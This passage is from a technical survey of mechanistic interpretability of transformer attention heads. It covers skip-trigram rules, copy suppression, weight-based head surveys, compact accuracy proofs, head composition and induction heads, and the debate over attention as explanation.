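| lambda | $\ | lambda | Writes the symbol's name in LaTeX |

Most of the skip-trigrams they found copy the source token, which fits the positive eigenvalues of these heads. Entries in the first table can be compared only within a destination's row, because only differences between one destination's scores affect the attention weights.

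### The factoring fault

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible skip-trigrams. A head stores them in two tables of 2.5 billion entries each, so it can't set them independently. The effect of source a on the logit of c at destination b is a product,

(weight that b gives a) × (effect of a on c),

and no factor depends on b and c together.

Suppose a head supports both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Attending to "keep" with a weight of 1 would raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 4 each, but "in" and "at" each attend to it with a weight of 0.5. The head therefore raises both logits by 2 after either word, which supports the unwanted "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" as much as the correct phrases. Reducing the attention from "at" to "keep" would weaken "at mind" and "at bay" equally.

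Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted skip-trigrams "bugs" and often saw them in their models, but did not measure how much they reduced accuracy. The model as a whole can avoid these bugs. A second head could handle "at bay" separately, or the direct path from the current token's embedding to the logits could lower the logit of "bay" after "in". The direct path would do this even in texts without "keep", however, so it corrects the error only on average.

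### Why the rules don't simply add up

How much a skip-trigram rule adds to the logits depends on what else is in the text, because under the softmax a source that matches one rule takes attention away from sources that match other rules. A list of skip-trigrams doesn't show this dependence.

Some tasks show that this makes a real difference. Suppose the model reads "same" or "opposite", then "yes" or "no", then an equals sign, and has to repeat the answer after "same" and reverse it after "opposite". If the rules added up, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" would be f(first word) + g(second word), with any constant absorbed into f. The task requires

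f(same) + g(yes) > 0 and f(opposite) + g(no) > 0,

f(same) + g(no) < 0 and f(opposite) + g(yes) < 0.

The two sums in the first line add up to a positive number, and the two in the second line add up to a negative one. But both totals contain the same four terms, which is a contradiction, so no set of independent skip-trigrams can solve the task.

Two attention heads can together repeat a "yes" or "no" that comes after "same" and reverse one that comes after "opposite". The first head gives "opposite" a score of 20, "yes" and "no" a score of 10, and everything else 0. It copies "yes" and "no" but writes nothing when it attends to "opposite", so it has an effect only after "same". The second head gives the score of 20 to "same" instead, writes nothing when it attends to that word, and writes the reverse of any "yes" or "no" it attends to. A reader can predict both heads from their tables,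 but only by putting the scores for the whole text through the softmax. The entry for "yes" alone would suggest that both heads always respond to it.

### Rules between features

After the first layer, the residual stream no longer consists of plain token embeddings, so *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) replaces tokens with sparse-autoencoder features. It tests the resulting rules on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

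For the source and destination sides, they used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 residual-stream features. They also trained a new autoencoder for each head, with 2,048 features, on the head's output before the matrix W_O. For an output feature with direction u, they calculated two numbers:

- the value score uᵀ W_V d_k, which measures how much source feature k promotes the output feature if the head attends to it;
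- the attention score d_qᵀ W_QK d_k, which measures how much destination feature q makes the head attend to source feature k.

If the value score of k and the attention score of q with k are both positive, the pair forms the rule [k] ... [q] → u. For example, one first-layer feature responds to "then" when "If" appears earlier. Its value score for "If" is 0.139, and the attention score of "then" with "If" is 0.132.

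Each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of source and destination features. To shorten the list, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 source features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 destination features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs in two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores, which gives 0.018 for "If ... then". The gradient-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by an extra factor, set to 1, and measures how quickly the output feature's activation changes with that factor. It averages the result over a small sample of text, so it requires running the model and can account for how often two features occur together.

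The rules predict that an output feature is active if, for at least one pair in the list, the destination feature is active at the current position and the source feature is active there or earlier. The prediction uses neither the softmax nor the strength of the features. Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features per head, using the positions where each feature was most active and an equal number of random positions where it was inactive. They measured precision (the share of predicted activations that were real), recall (the share of real activations that the rules predicted) and F1, which combines the two.

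Adding rules improved the approximation. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules than the weight-based one, but had lower precision. F1 was generally lower in higher layers, and features there needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 rules describe a majority of the features well.

The result is encouraging, but the test is lenient. Half of the examples are active, so predicting "active" every time would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A set of rules that never predicts an activation gets a precision of 1 by convention, which can make very short lists look better than they are. Random inactive positions rarely resemble the active ones, so the test seldom detects a rule that applies too broadly. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their evaluation favours recall over precision.

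The method also assumes that the same source feature attracts the head's attention and determines its output. This fails for a head that always attends to the preceding token and outputs whether that token is an adjective, because the token's position determines the attention, while its part of speech determines the output. In higher layers, a feature may also depend on a pattern of three or more tokens, which a rule with one source and one destination can't express.

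### Absence and counting rules

Skip-trigrams describe what has to be in the text, but Friedman and colleagues also looked for features that depend on something being absent. One first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", so it seems to mark the end of a web address, but it stays off if "twitter" appears in the address. The attention score of "com" is 0.097 with "twitter" and 0.079 with "://", so "twitter" draws attention away from "://". The value score of "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". Since the score for "twitter" is so close to zero, the feature probably stays off because the head attends less to "://" rather than because "twitter" suppresses it.

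Other features depend on how many times a word occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer that tends to be more active if "games" appears several times. They found only a few such counting rules and did not estimate how common they are.

Both kinds of rule follow from the softmax. Suppose a head always has a sink with a score of 2. Source k has a score of 4, a distractor has 6, and a weaker source w has 0. Attending to k or w adds 1 to the output feature per unit of attention weight, while attending to the sink or the distractor adds nothing. The feature is active when it exceeds 0.3.

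| Sources besides the sink | Input to the feature | Active? |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.88 | Yes |
| k and one distractor | 0.12 | No |
| k and two distractors | 0.06 | No |
| One copy of w | 0.12 | No |
| Three copies of w | 0.29 | No |
| Four copies of w | 0.35 | Yes |

The first three rows form an absence rule, "k without the distractor", and the last three form a counting rule, "at least four copies of w". If two kinds of source have equal scores and opposite values, the head can also compare how often each occurs. With *a* copies of one, *b* copies of the other and no other sources, the input to the feature is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), so its sign shows which is more common. A head could use this to check whether a text has more opening than closing brackets.

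To find out how common absence rules are, Friedman and colleagues took each feature's strongest pair, k and q, and searched for a distractor, meaning another source feature with a higher attention score for q and a negative value score. In the first layer, they found a distractor for over a fourth of features according to the paper's abstract, and over a third according to its introduction. Both can be true, and the text of the results doesn't give an exact figure. Over all layers, they found a distractor for most features, and the share rises with depth.

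These counts are weak evidence, because one suitable feature among 24,576 is enough to give a rule a distractor. If half of all features had negative value scores, and five features had higher attention scores than k, chance alone would produce a distractor 97% of the time. The behaviour of the features is more informative. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active on average in those examples. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues also added the distracting word to the start of real texts. The activation fell further with each added copy, up to four. Any extra word takes some attention, so adding neutral words for comparison would have shown how much of the drop was specific to the distractor.

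### Copy suppression

A more detailed test of a single head dates from 2023. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), which other researchers had seen working against the correct answer on several narrow tasks. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. As a rule, this is

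[X] ... [position where the model is about to predict X] → not X.

McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of the rule in the weights. They represented each source token by the first MLP's output for that token, which is closer than the plain embedding to what later layers read. In the expanded output-value matrix, 84.7% of tokens were each among the ten tokens that they themselves suppressed most. For the query-key half, the researchers represented the model's prediction by the predicted token's unembedding vector. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, this vector scored highest with its own token.

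The output half of the rule also held on real text. In 78.2% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten that the head's direct effect suppressed most.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For the output half, they kept only the part of each source's contribution that lowers that source's own logit. For the attention half, they kept only the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that position. If D is the average change in the predictions after this removal, and D₀ the average change after replacing the head's direct effect with its mean, the share explained is 1 − D/D₀:

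| What the test restricts | Share of the head's effect explained |
|---|---|
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the share was 88.1%.

McDougall and colleagues chose the source tokens using the model's actual predictions on each text, and the tokens they kept retained their real attention weights, so the 95.2% doesn't mean that W_QK predicts the head's attention almost perfectly. They recovered less of the effect when they restricted the queries to the unembedding directions that the rule refers to. They also note that their account doesn't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a token. The weights therefore show what this head does, but predicting its effect on a given text still requires running the model.

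Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. Removing the heads that copy a name leaves this head with less to suppress, so the output changes less than expected. On the indirect object task, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of such compensation. Unlike attention self-repair, the effect involves different heads in different layers.

### Surveying every head through W_OV

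Studying each head in this detail would take a long time. MAPS, the method Elhelo and Geva used in 2024 to test the expanded output-value matrix, instead scores every head in a model for relations such as country to capital. For most relations in Llama-3.1 8B, these scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with the heads' real outputs when the heads attended only to the word itself.

The method also works for words that span several tokens, although the matrix has no column for them. Elhelo and Geva tested 64 combinations of models and relations on such words. In 53 of them, the correlation was similar to or higher than the one for single tokens, and in the other 11 it was at least 0.63.

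To find relations that a predefined list would miss, Elhelo and Geva examined all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. For each head, they selected the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_OV lengthens most, relative to their original length. They then listed the five tokens that the head promotes most for each of the 30 and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of heads. The share of heads with a pattern was 60% to 96% in middle and upper layers but 20% to 60% in early layers and the last ones. One head, for example, maps units of time to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of the cases that human judges checked, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern.

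MAPS also identified all the name-copying and capital-city heads that earlier studies had found in GPT-2 small and medium, as well as 25 and 46 others that do similar things. A head with a similar W_OV isn't necessarily active on the same task, because where it attends depends on W_QK, which MAPS doesn't use. For example, a head that maps countries to capitals won't do so in a text where it never attends to a country. Many heads also have several functions, and the surrounding text can determine which one they perform.

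### Attention in the first layer

In the first layer, W_QK is easier to use because its inputs are known in advance. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits each first-layer score in GPT-2 small into six terms. Four pair token and position vectors, as O'Desky also describes, and the other two come from the query bias. Earlier token-by-token analyses ignored layer normalisation, but this one keeps its divisors, so the six terms add up to the score exactly, apart from an amount that all sources share.

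Kamoda and colleagues used the terms to study detokenisation, in which early layers join the pieces of a split word. For the destination token "iens", head 7 gives its highest token-to-token scores to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". They tested this across the vocabulary by checking whether high scores go to tokens that often precede the destination token in real text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 1 averaged 0.40. Head 1 gives higher scores to tokens identical to the destination, which rarely help to complete a word.

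The position terms favour nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues calculated the attention weights that these terms alone would produce at position 500 and compared them with average attention weights on real text. The two were similar for head 7, but for head 1 the position terms wrongly predicted that the head would attend mostly to its own position. The reason is visible in the model's weights, where head 1's token-to-token terms range from about −50 to 100 and its position-to-position terms only from −40 to 0. A prediction from one kind of term is reliable only if the other terms vary less.

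Normalisation also explains why these heads can use the first token as a sink. The position vector there is unusually large, so normalisation divides the token's scores by an unusually large number. The token's position score is negative before division, so this brings it closer to zero. The first token therefore scores higher than it otherwise would, although nearby tokens can outscore it in long texts. This analysis relies on GPT-2's learned position vectors and query biases, which many newer models lack. It also doesn't explain how the model avoids joining words that are already complete.

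*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reviews other analyses that use only weights. Several of them decompose W_QK and W_OV into singular directions instead of listing pairs of tokens.

### Guaranteed accuracy

The tests so far use samples of text, so a rule may still fail on other text. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used rules read off the weights to prove how accurate a model is over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 models, each with one layer, one head and no MLPs or normalisation, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

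The rule is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Scores hardly depend on the destination and rise by about 1.24 for each step up in the source number, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one. The hardest inputs contain the largest number once and the next smaller one three times. The largest then gets 1 / (1 + 3/3.44) = 53% of the attention. With a fourth copy of the smaller number, it would get less than half, so the rule may not work for five numbers even if it works for four.

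A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, inputs. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues used a convexity property of the softmax. Let s_j be the score of source j. For a particular wrong answer, let d be the direct path's contribution to the correct logit minus the wrong one, and let g_j be the contribution of source j to the same difference at a weight of 1. The model prefers the correct answer if

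d + Σ A_j g_j > 0.

Since the weights sum to one, multiplying by the softmax's denominator gives

Σ exp(s_j) (d + g_j) > 0.

With the denominator gone, each source adds its own term to the sum. If we fix the largest number and the last number, and ignore the small effects of position, the term for each remaining place depends only on the number there. The sum is therefore smallest when every remaining place holds the number with the lowest term. If the model is correct on all such "pure" inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also correct on every mixture of them. To account for position, Gross and colleagues assumed the worst possible order of the numbers.

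This works for any scores, so the proof doesn't need to approximate the softmax. It does need the exact matrices. Shorter proofs replace some of these with simpler versions and assume the worst about the error:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average over models | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Pure inputs, exact matrices | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Shorter proof that also uses the rule for attention | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

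The expanded query-key matrix is almost the product of a single column and a single row. Its largest singular value is about 620 times the next, so the rule "larger numbers score higher" describes it very well. Even so, when Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately and combined the worst cases, the possible error became so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. In practice these errors mostly cancel, but a proof must show that they do. Models whose query-key matrix was closer to this form tended to have better guarantees, which suggests that the guarantee measures how accurate the rule is.

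Proofs of this kind have so far covered very small models. Larger models add MLPs, normalisation and more layers, each of which introduces errors that can compound.

### Letting language models find the rules

Language models can also propose rules for where a head attends. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 summaries of a head's attention patterns and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text. Because these programs are based on observed behaviour and not on W_QK, they show how regular a head's attention is, whether or not the rule can be read off the weights.

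A program's score is the overlap between the predicted and real attention patterns, divided by their union. Using the best program in the whole collection for each head gave an average score of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so a score of 69% means that the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place. Claude wrote each program for a particular head, but for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 the best match was a program written for a different head. Using those programs raised the average score by 15 percentage points. Many programs evidently capture patterns that are common to several heads rather than specific to one.

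Hayes and colleagues then replaced real attention patterns with the programs' predictions. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, while programs from the wrong category raised it more than tenfold when only 5% to 10% of heads were replaced. But many of the heads that are easiest to predict mainly attend to the first token. In TinyLlama, removing such heads did no more harm than using the programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. A program can therefore predict a head's usual pattern accurately and still miss the few occasions when the head matters.

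In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) tested the opposite approach, using weights and no text. Claude Opus 5.5 received the middle layers of three small character-level models, without their embeddings or unembeddings, and had to identify the induction heads. It could do calculations on the matrices but not run any part of the model. In all 15 attempts, it named the one head per model that Kundu had measured as a clear induction head. Every head it named also had a higher measured score than every head it left out.

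It was less accurate at deciding which heads to count as induction heads. It often included heads with much weaker induction behaviour, so the average F1 was 0.70. The weights were thus enough to rank the induction heads but not to determine how strong each one's induction behaviour is. For heads that attend to the preceding token, F1 was 0.78. In one model it missed the strongest of these heads because it had concluded that they must be in the first layer.

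### Which heads the weights predict

Friedman and colleagues describe early heads best, while Elhelo and Geva find more recognisable heads in the middle and upper layers. The difference comes from what each method requires, since a rule needs both an interpretable input and an interpretable output. In the first layer the inputs are tokens and positions, but the outputs mostly serve later layers and may not correspond to words, so Friedman and colleagues use output features to describe them. Near the end of the model, the outputs act on the logits directly, and MAPS works to the extent that a word's vector still resembles its embedding in the directions that W_OV reads.

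Attention is harder to predict than output because it also depends on the other sources. It is most predictable when one kind of term dominates the scores, as in the models of Gross and colleagues, where attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number. It is least predictable from a list of rules when several sources have similar scores or a rare distractor can take the attention. For a first-layer head, one can check this in advance by comparing the ranges of the different terms, as Kamoda and colleagues did. For a later head, the terms also include what earlier heads wrote. The copy-suppression head, for example, attends according to a prediction made by earlier layers, so its W_QK alone is not enough to predict when it will act.

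## How heads combine across layers

Like other heads after the first layer, the copy-suppression head receives inputs that contain what earlier layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues worked out how heads can build on each other in the simplest case, an attention-only model with two layers. Below, h is a head in the first layer, g is a head in the second, and the formulas leave out normalisation.

### A sum over paths

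The first layer turns the vector x_i at each position into

x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h x_j.

The second layer reads these vectors instead of the plain embeddings. If we substitute them into the formula for the second layer and multiply out, the final vector at position i is a sum with one term for each path through the model:

| Path | Contribution at position i | Number of paths with 12 heads per layer |
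|---|---|---|
| Direct, through no head | x_i | 1 |
| Through one first-layer head | Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h x_j | 12 |
| Through one second-layer head | Σ_j A^g_ij W_OV^g x_j | 12 |
| Through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head | Σ_k (A^g A^h)_ik W_OV^g W_OV^h x_k | 144 |

Multiplying each term by the unembedding gives its contribution to the logits. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can only encode which tokens tend to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

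Elhage and colleagues call each pair of heads in the last row a virtual head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. The weight on source k at destination i is Σ_j A^g_ij A^h_jk, which sums over every intermediate position j. These weights are never negative and still sum to one for each destination. The virtual head's output-value matrix is the product W_OV^g W_OV^h. With the patterns frozen, a virtual head is therefore linear, like an ordinary head.

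If both heads attend to the preceding token, for example, their virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, perhaps because virtual heads already do this. Virtual heads also far outnumber real ones. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs and 380,160 triples of heads in different layers.

### Three kinds of composition

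A later head can read an earlier head's output through its value, query or key. Value-composition produces virtual heads, while query-composition and key-composition affect where the later head attends.

If the first layer has 12 heads, each destination or source vector that a second-layer head reads is a sum of 13 parts. The attention score is therefore an exact sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One involves only the embeddings, 12 involve only query-composition, 12 involve only key-composition, and 144 involve both. The softmax then converts the total into a weight, so we can't find the effect of query- or key-composition on the head's output by multiplying matrices, although we can for a virtual head.

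Suppose we add a second layer with an identical copy of the head from the small example. The head takes its query from the first coordinate and its key and value from the second, and it writes to the first. The copy therefore composes with the original only through its query. The first layer changes x3 from (1, 1) to (1.937, 1), which raises the copy's query at that position from 1 to 1.937. The scores of x2 and x3 rise from 2 to 3.87, and the copy writes 0.990 instead of 0.937. The output changes little even though the scores almost double, because x1 had only 0.063 of the weight in the first layer, and no more than that could shift to x2 and x3.

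### Induction heads

In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the main use of composition was to build induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Take the text START A B C A, where START is a special first token. The model can predict B as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes W_OV^prev x_(j−1) there. The vector at B now contains a trace of A.
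2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final A forms its query from A. Its score for a source j includes the term x_iᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev x_(j−1), which is large if the token before j is the same as the current token. This is true only at B.
3. The head attends to B, and its W_OV raises the logit of B.

If the match adds 6 to the score of B and the other four scores are 0, B gets exp(6) / (exp(6) + 4) = 99% of the attention. Step 2 is key-composition. Without it, the vector at B would contain no information about the preceding token, so the head's score for B could not depend on whether B followed A.

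A skip-trigram can also copy a token, but only where the model has learned that this token is plausible after the current one. Induction heads don't depend on such learned pairings. Elhage and colleagues tested them on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token that came next in the earlier copy. When the current token had not appeared earlier, they attended to the first token and did almost nothing.

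If this explanation is right, W_OV should copy and the matrix in step 2 should match tokens with themselves, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues once expanded to tokens. This was true of all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had first noticed these heads because of their strong key-composition, but the positive signs are still evidence for the explanation, since a large matrix product can just as well have negative eigenvalues.

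### The composition score and its correction

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured how large the product of two heads' matrices is, relative to the matrices themselves:

composition score = ‖M W_OV^h‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OV^h‖).

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. M is (W_QK^g)ᵀ for query-composition, W_QK^g for key-composition and W_OV^g for value-composition. The score lies between 0 and 1. For the small head and its copy, it is 1 for query-composition and 0 for key- and value-composition. For matrices with random orientations, the squared score averages 1/d, where d is the length of the residual vector, so a typical chance score in GPT-2 small is 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtract the chance level from the score.

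In the two-layer model, the scores at first showed only key-composition, between a single previous-token head and some second-layer heads, which turned out to be the induction heads. But the software had an error. It reordered the factors of the matrix products to save time, which is harmless for eigenvalues but can change the norm. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB is zero but BA has norm 1.

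The program had accidentally measured how much an induction head's query reads from the subspace that the previous-token head writes to. Matching requires this overlap, so in the one affected diagram the induction heads stood out, other composition disappeared, and the model looked simpler than it is. The corrected scores still show the link to the previous-token head, but they also show more composition elsewhere. For instance, two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

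Even correctly calculated scores can be misleading. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that heads known to interact in GPT-2 small didn't reliably have higher scores than random heads. One reason is that the score gives most weight to the directions where the two matrices are strongest, and heads may pass information through weaker ones. The score also can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether the earlier head increases or decreases attention.

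A large product of weights may also have no use on real text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic, expands a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a logit raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. These connections are matrix products of the same kind as those used in composition scores, though they aren't composition scores themselves.

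### Measuring virtual heads by repeated runs

Composition scores also consider one pair at a time, so many weak virtual heads could still matter together. We can't simply switch virtual heads off, because the model never computes their outputs separately. Elhage and colleagues instead ran the model several times with frozen attention patterns:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
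2. Run it again with these patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path remains.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2 while saving the new ones. This includes all paths through at most one head.
4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3, which adds the paths through two heads.

In a two-layer model, the fourth run reproduces the original output. The difference in loss between the third and fourth runs is therefore the combined contribution of all the virtual heads. This contribution was small. Most of the benefit from single heads came from the second layer.

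Composition could still have been important, because every run used the attention patterns of the intact model. Those patterns already include the effects of query- and key-composition, so the induction heads kept attending to the right tokens. The test isolates value-composition, which Elhage and colleagues expected to matter more in larger models.

### Channels of one or two dimensions

Merullo and colleagues improved the composition score by splitting each matrix into singular directions. The singular value decomposition writes W_OV as a sum of 64 components,

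W_OV = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ,

where each component reads one direction v_k of the source vector and writes one direction u_k. They then calculated a separate composition score for each component.

They tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified which heads interact. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice. Inhibition heads read this through value-composition and affect the query of a mover head, which then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

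For most of these links, one or two components stood out. In one inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8), a single component's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate-token head used two components. But no component stood out in the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, the best-known case of key-composition. That link may use many directions because it has to distinguish all the tokens in the vocabulary, whereas an inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid.

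To check that the components matter, Merullo and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the mover head's attention weight on the correct name minus its weight on the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though for one of the four heads it had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head lowered the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. The component with the largest singular value is therefore not necessarily the one a head uses to communicate, which helps explain why the undivided score is so noisy.

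Replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its component's output direction made the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, depending on the sign of the multiple. So the component carries a position rather than a particular name. Merullo and colleagues then used three such components on a harder task, in which the model reads a list of objects, reads it again with one missing, and has to name that object. Setting the components according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's level for four. This intervention requires knowing the answer's position in advance, so it shows what the components can control but does not repair the model.

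The method mostly confirmed links that were already known. Starting from one known inhibition component, Merullo and colleagues could recover much of the circuit from the weights, but they judged this by eye. They also didn't extend the query and key scores to models with rotary encoding, where W_QK changes with the distance between tokens.

### The projection kernel

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, from January 2026, takes a different approach and ignores the strength of the directions altogether. It compares the subspace that an earlier head can write to with the subspace that a later head's query, key or value reads. The kernel is

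Σ cos² θ_m,

where the θ_m are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, and each further angle is the smallest among the directions at right angles to those already chosen. For heads of size 64, the kernel ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would have a value of about 64²/768 = 5.3.

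In a two-layer model, the kernel was large for the links between each of the two previous-token heads and the strongest induction head, and small for all others. The composition score identified only one of these two links and was higher for many unrelated pairs of heads.

For larger models, the researchers ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and tested whether heads from the known circuit for indirect object identification appeared near the top. They summarized precision and recall over the whole ranking in one number, where 1 is perfect. In GPT-2 small, a quarter of the heads count as part of the circuit, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. Averaged over queries, keys and values, the results were:

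| Model | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.265 | 0.395 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.141 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.190 | 0.251 |

The kernel did better in all three models, while the composition score was hardly better than chance in GPT-2 small. But the test is indirect, because it measures whether the heads in a pair belong to the circuit, not whether they communicate. Some known links, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head, had low values. For values in GPT-2 small, two general measures of matrix similarity scored above 0.4, compared with 0.289 for the kernel.

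Merullo and colleagues found that heads can communicate through a single direction. Because the kernel ignores strength, that direction can add at most 1 to it, so a pair with a broad but unused overlap can easily rank higher.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

Measures based only on weights give each pair of heads the same score on every text. ACC++, which Franco and colleagues published in February 2026, searches for what caused a head to attend to a particular source on a particular prompt. It removes contributions until the head no longer attends there. Each contribution comes from one earlier component, either a head or an MLP, along one singular direction of W_QK. ACC++ then repeats the search for each earlier head it finds, which produces a graph for the whole prompt. To handle rotary encoding, it applies the rotations to the residual vectors, so each head needs only one matrix.

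On a task about gendered pronouns, the average number of links for Gemma-2 2B was 7, down from 806 with the previous version of the method. Most links used a single direction, which agrees with what Merullo and colleagues found for inhibition heads.

The graphs also show differences between prompts that a fixed score can't capture. In GPT-2 small, they fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. The same mover head is active in both groups, but the inputs to its query have nearly unrelated or opposite directions, with a negative cosine similarity. If the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and an inhibition head writes the same signal at the destination. If the correct name comes first, this signal can't identify it, and the mover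 head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the graphs instead fell into groups based on the wording of the prompt.

These descriptions are only suggestive. Franco and colleagues count a signal as interpretable if a language model judges that its description fits the signal's strongest examples significantly more often than random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also can't trace through an MLP. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it traces a later head's attention to "Dallas" back to an MLP in layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B, but can't identify what caused that MLP's output.

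### The debate over attention as explanation

Composition also clarifies an older dispute about whether attention weights show which words a model relied on. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they mostly don't. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was mainly about text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, not transformers. In these classifiers, a recurrent network first reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each word already contains information about the other words.

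Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65. For posts about hockey and baseball, it rose from about 0.1 to 0.65. Part of this increase is automatic, because they held the attention weights fixed when calculating gradients, which makes each word's gradient in the simple model proportional to its weight. But correlations with the effect of deleting a word, which don't have this problem, also rose by about 0.375 on average. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the weaker correlations, because it mixes the words before attention.

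*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that one could often shuffle the attention weights, or replace them with very different ones, without changing the prediction much. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this treats the weights as independent of the rest of the model, although the model computes them with parameters it learned together with the others. They added that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

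Wiegreffe and Pinter found that giving every word the same attention weight lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so these datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. When the task was detecting diabetes from hospital records, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706. They then used the learned weights in a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. For diabetes, this model reached an F1 of 0.753, compared with 0.404 with equal weights and 0.699 when it learned its own. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter. But they could also train whole models that made nearly the same predictions with quite different weights, so the weights don't identify a unique reason for a prediction.

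Elhage and colleagues argue that a head's attention pattern can be taken at face value, provided one also considers W_OV, when the head acts alone in an attention-only model. The head then moves information from the tokens it attends to, and W_OV determines how that information affects the logits. With value-composition, the information may come from a different token. If a first-layer head has copied "Harry" to the position of "Potter", a second-layer head that attends to "Potter" may be moving "Harry". With query- or key-composition, a head can matter because it changes where another head attends, which its own pattern doesn't show.

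An induction head's attention pattern is informative because it shows which earlier token the model predicts will recur. The previous-token head's pattern shows only that it attends one token back, and its direct effect on the logits doesn't reveal its main purpose. Gradients, which Jain and Wallace used as their standard, can also fail here. When an induction head attends almost entirely to one source, saturation makes the token before that source appear unimportant, even though that token determined where the head attended.

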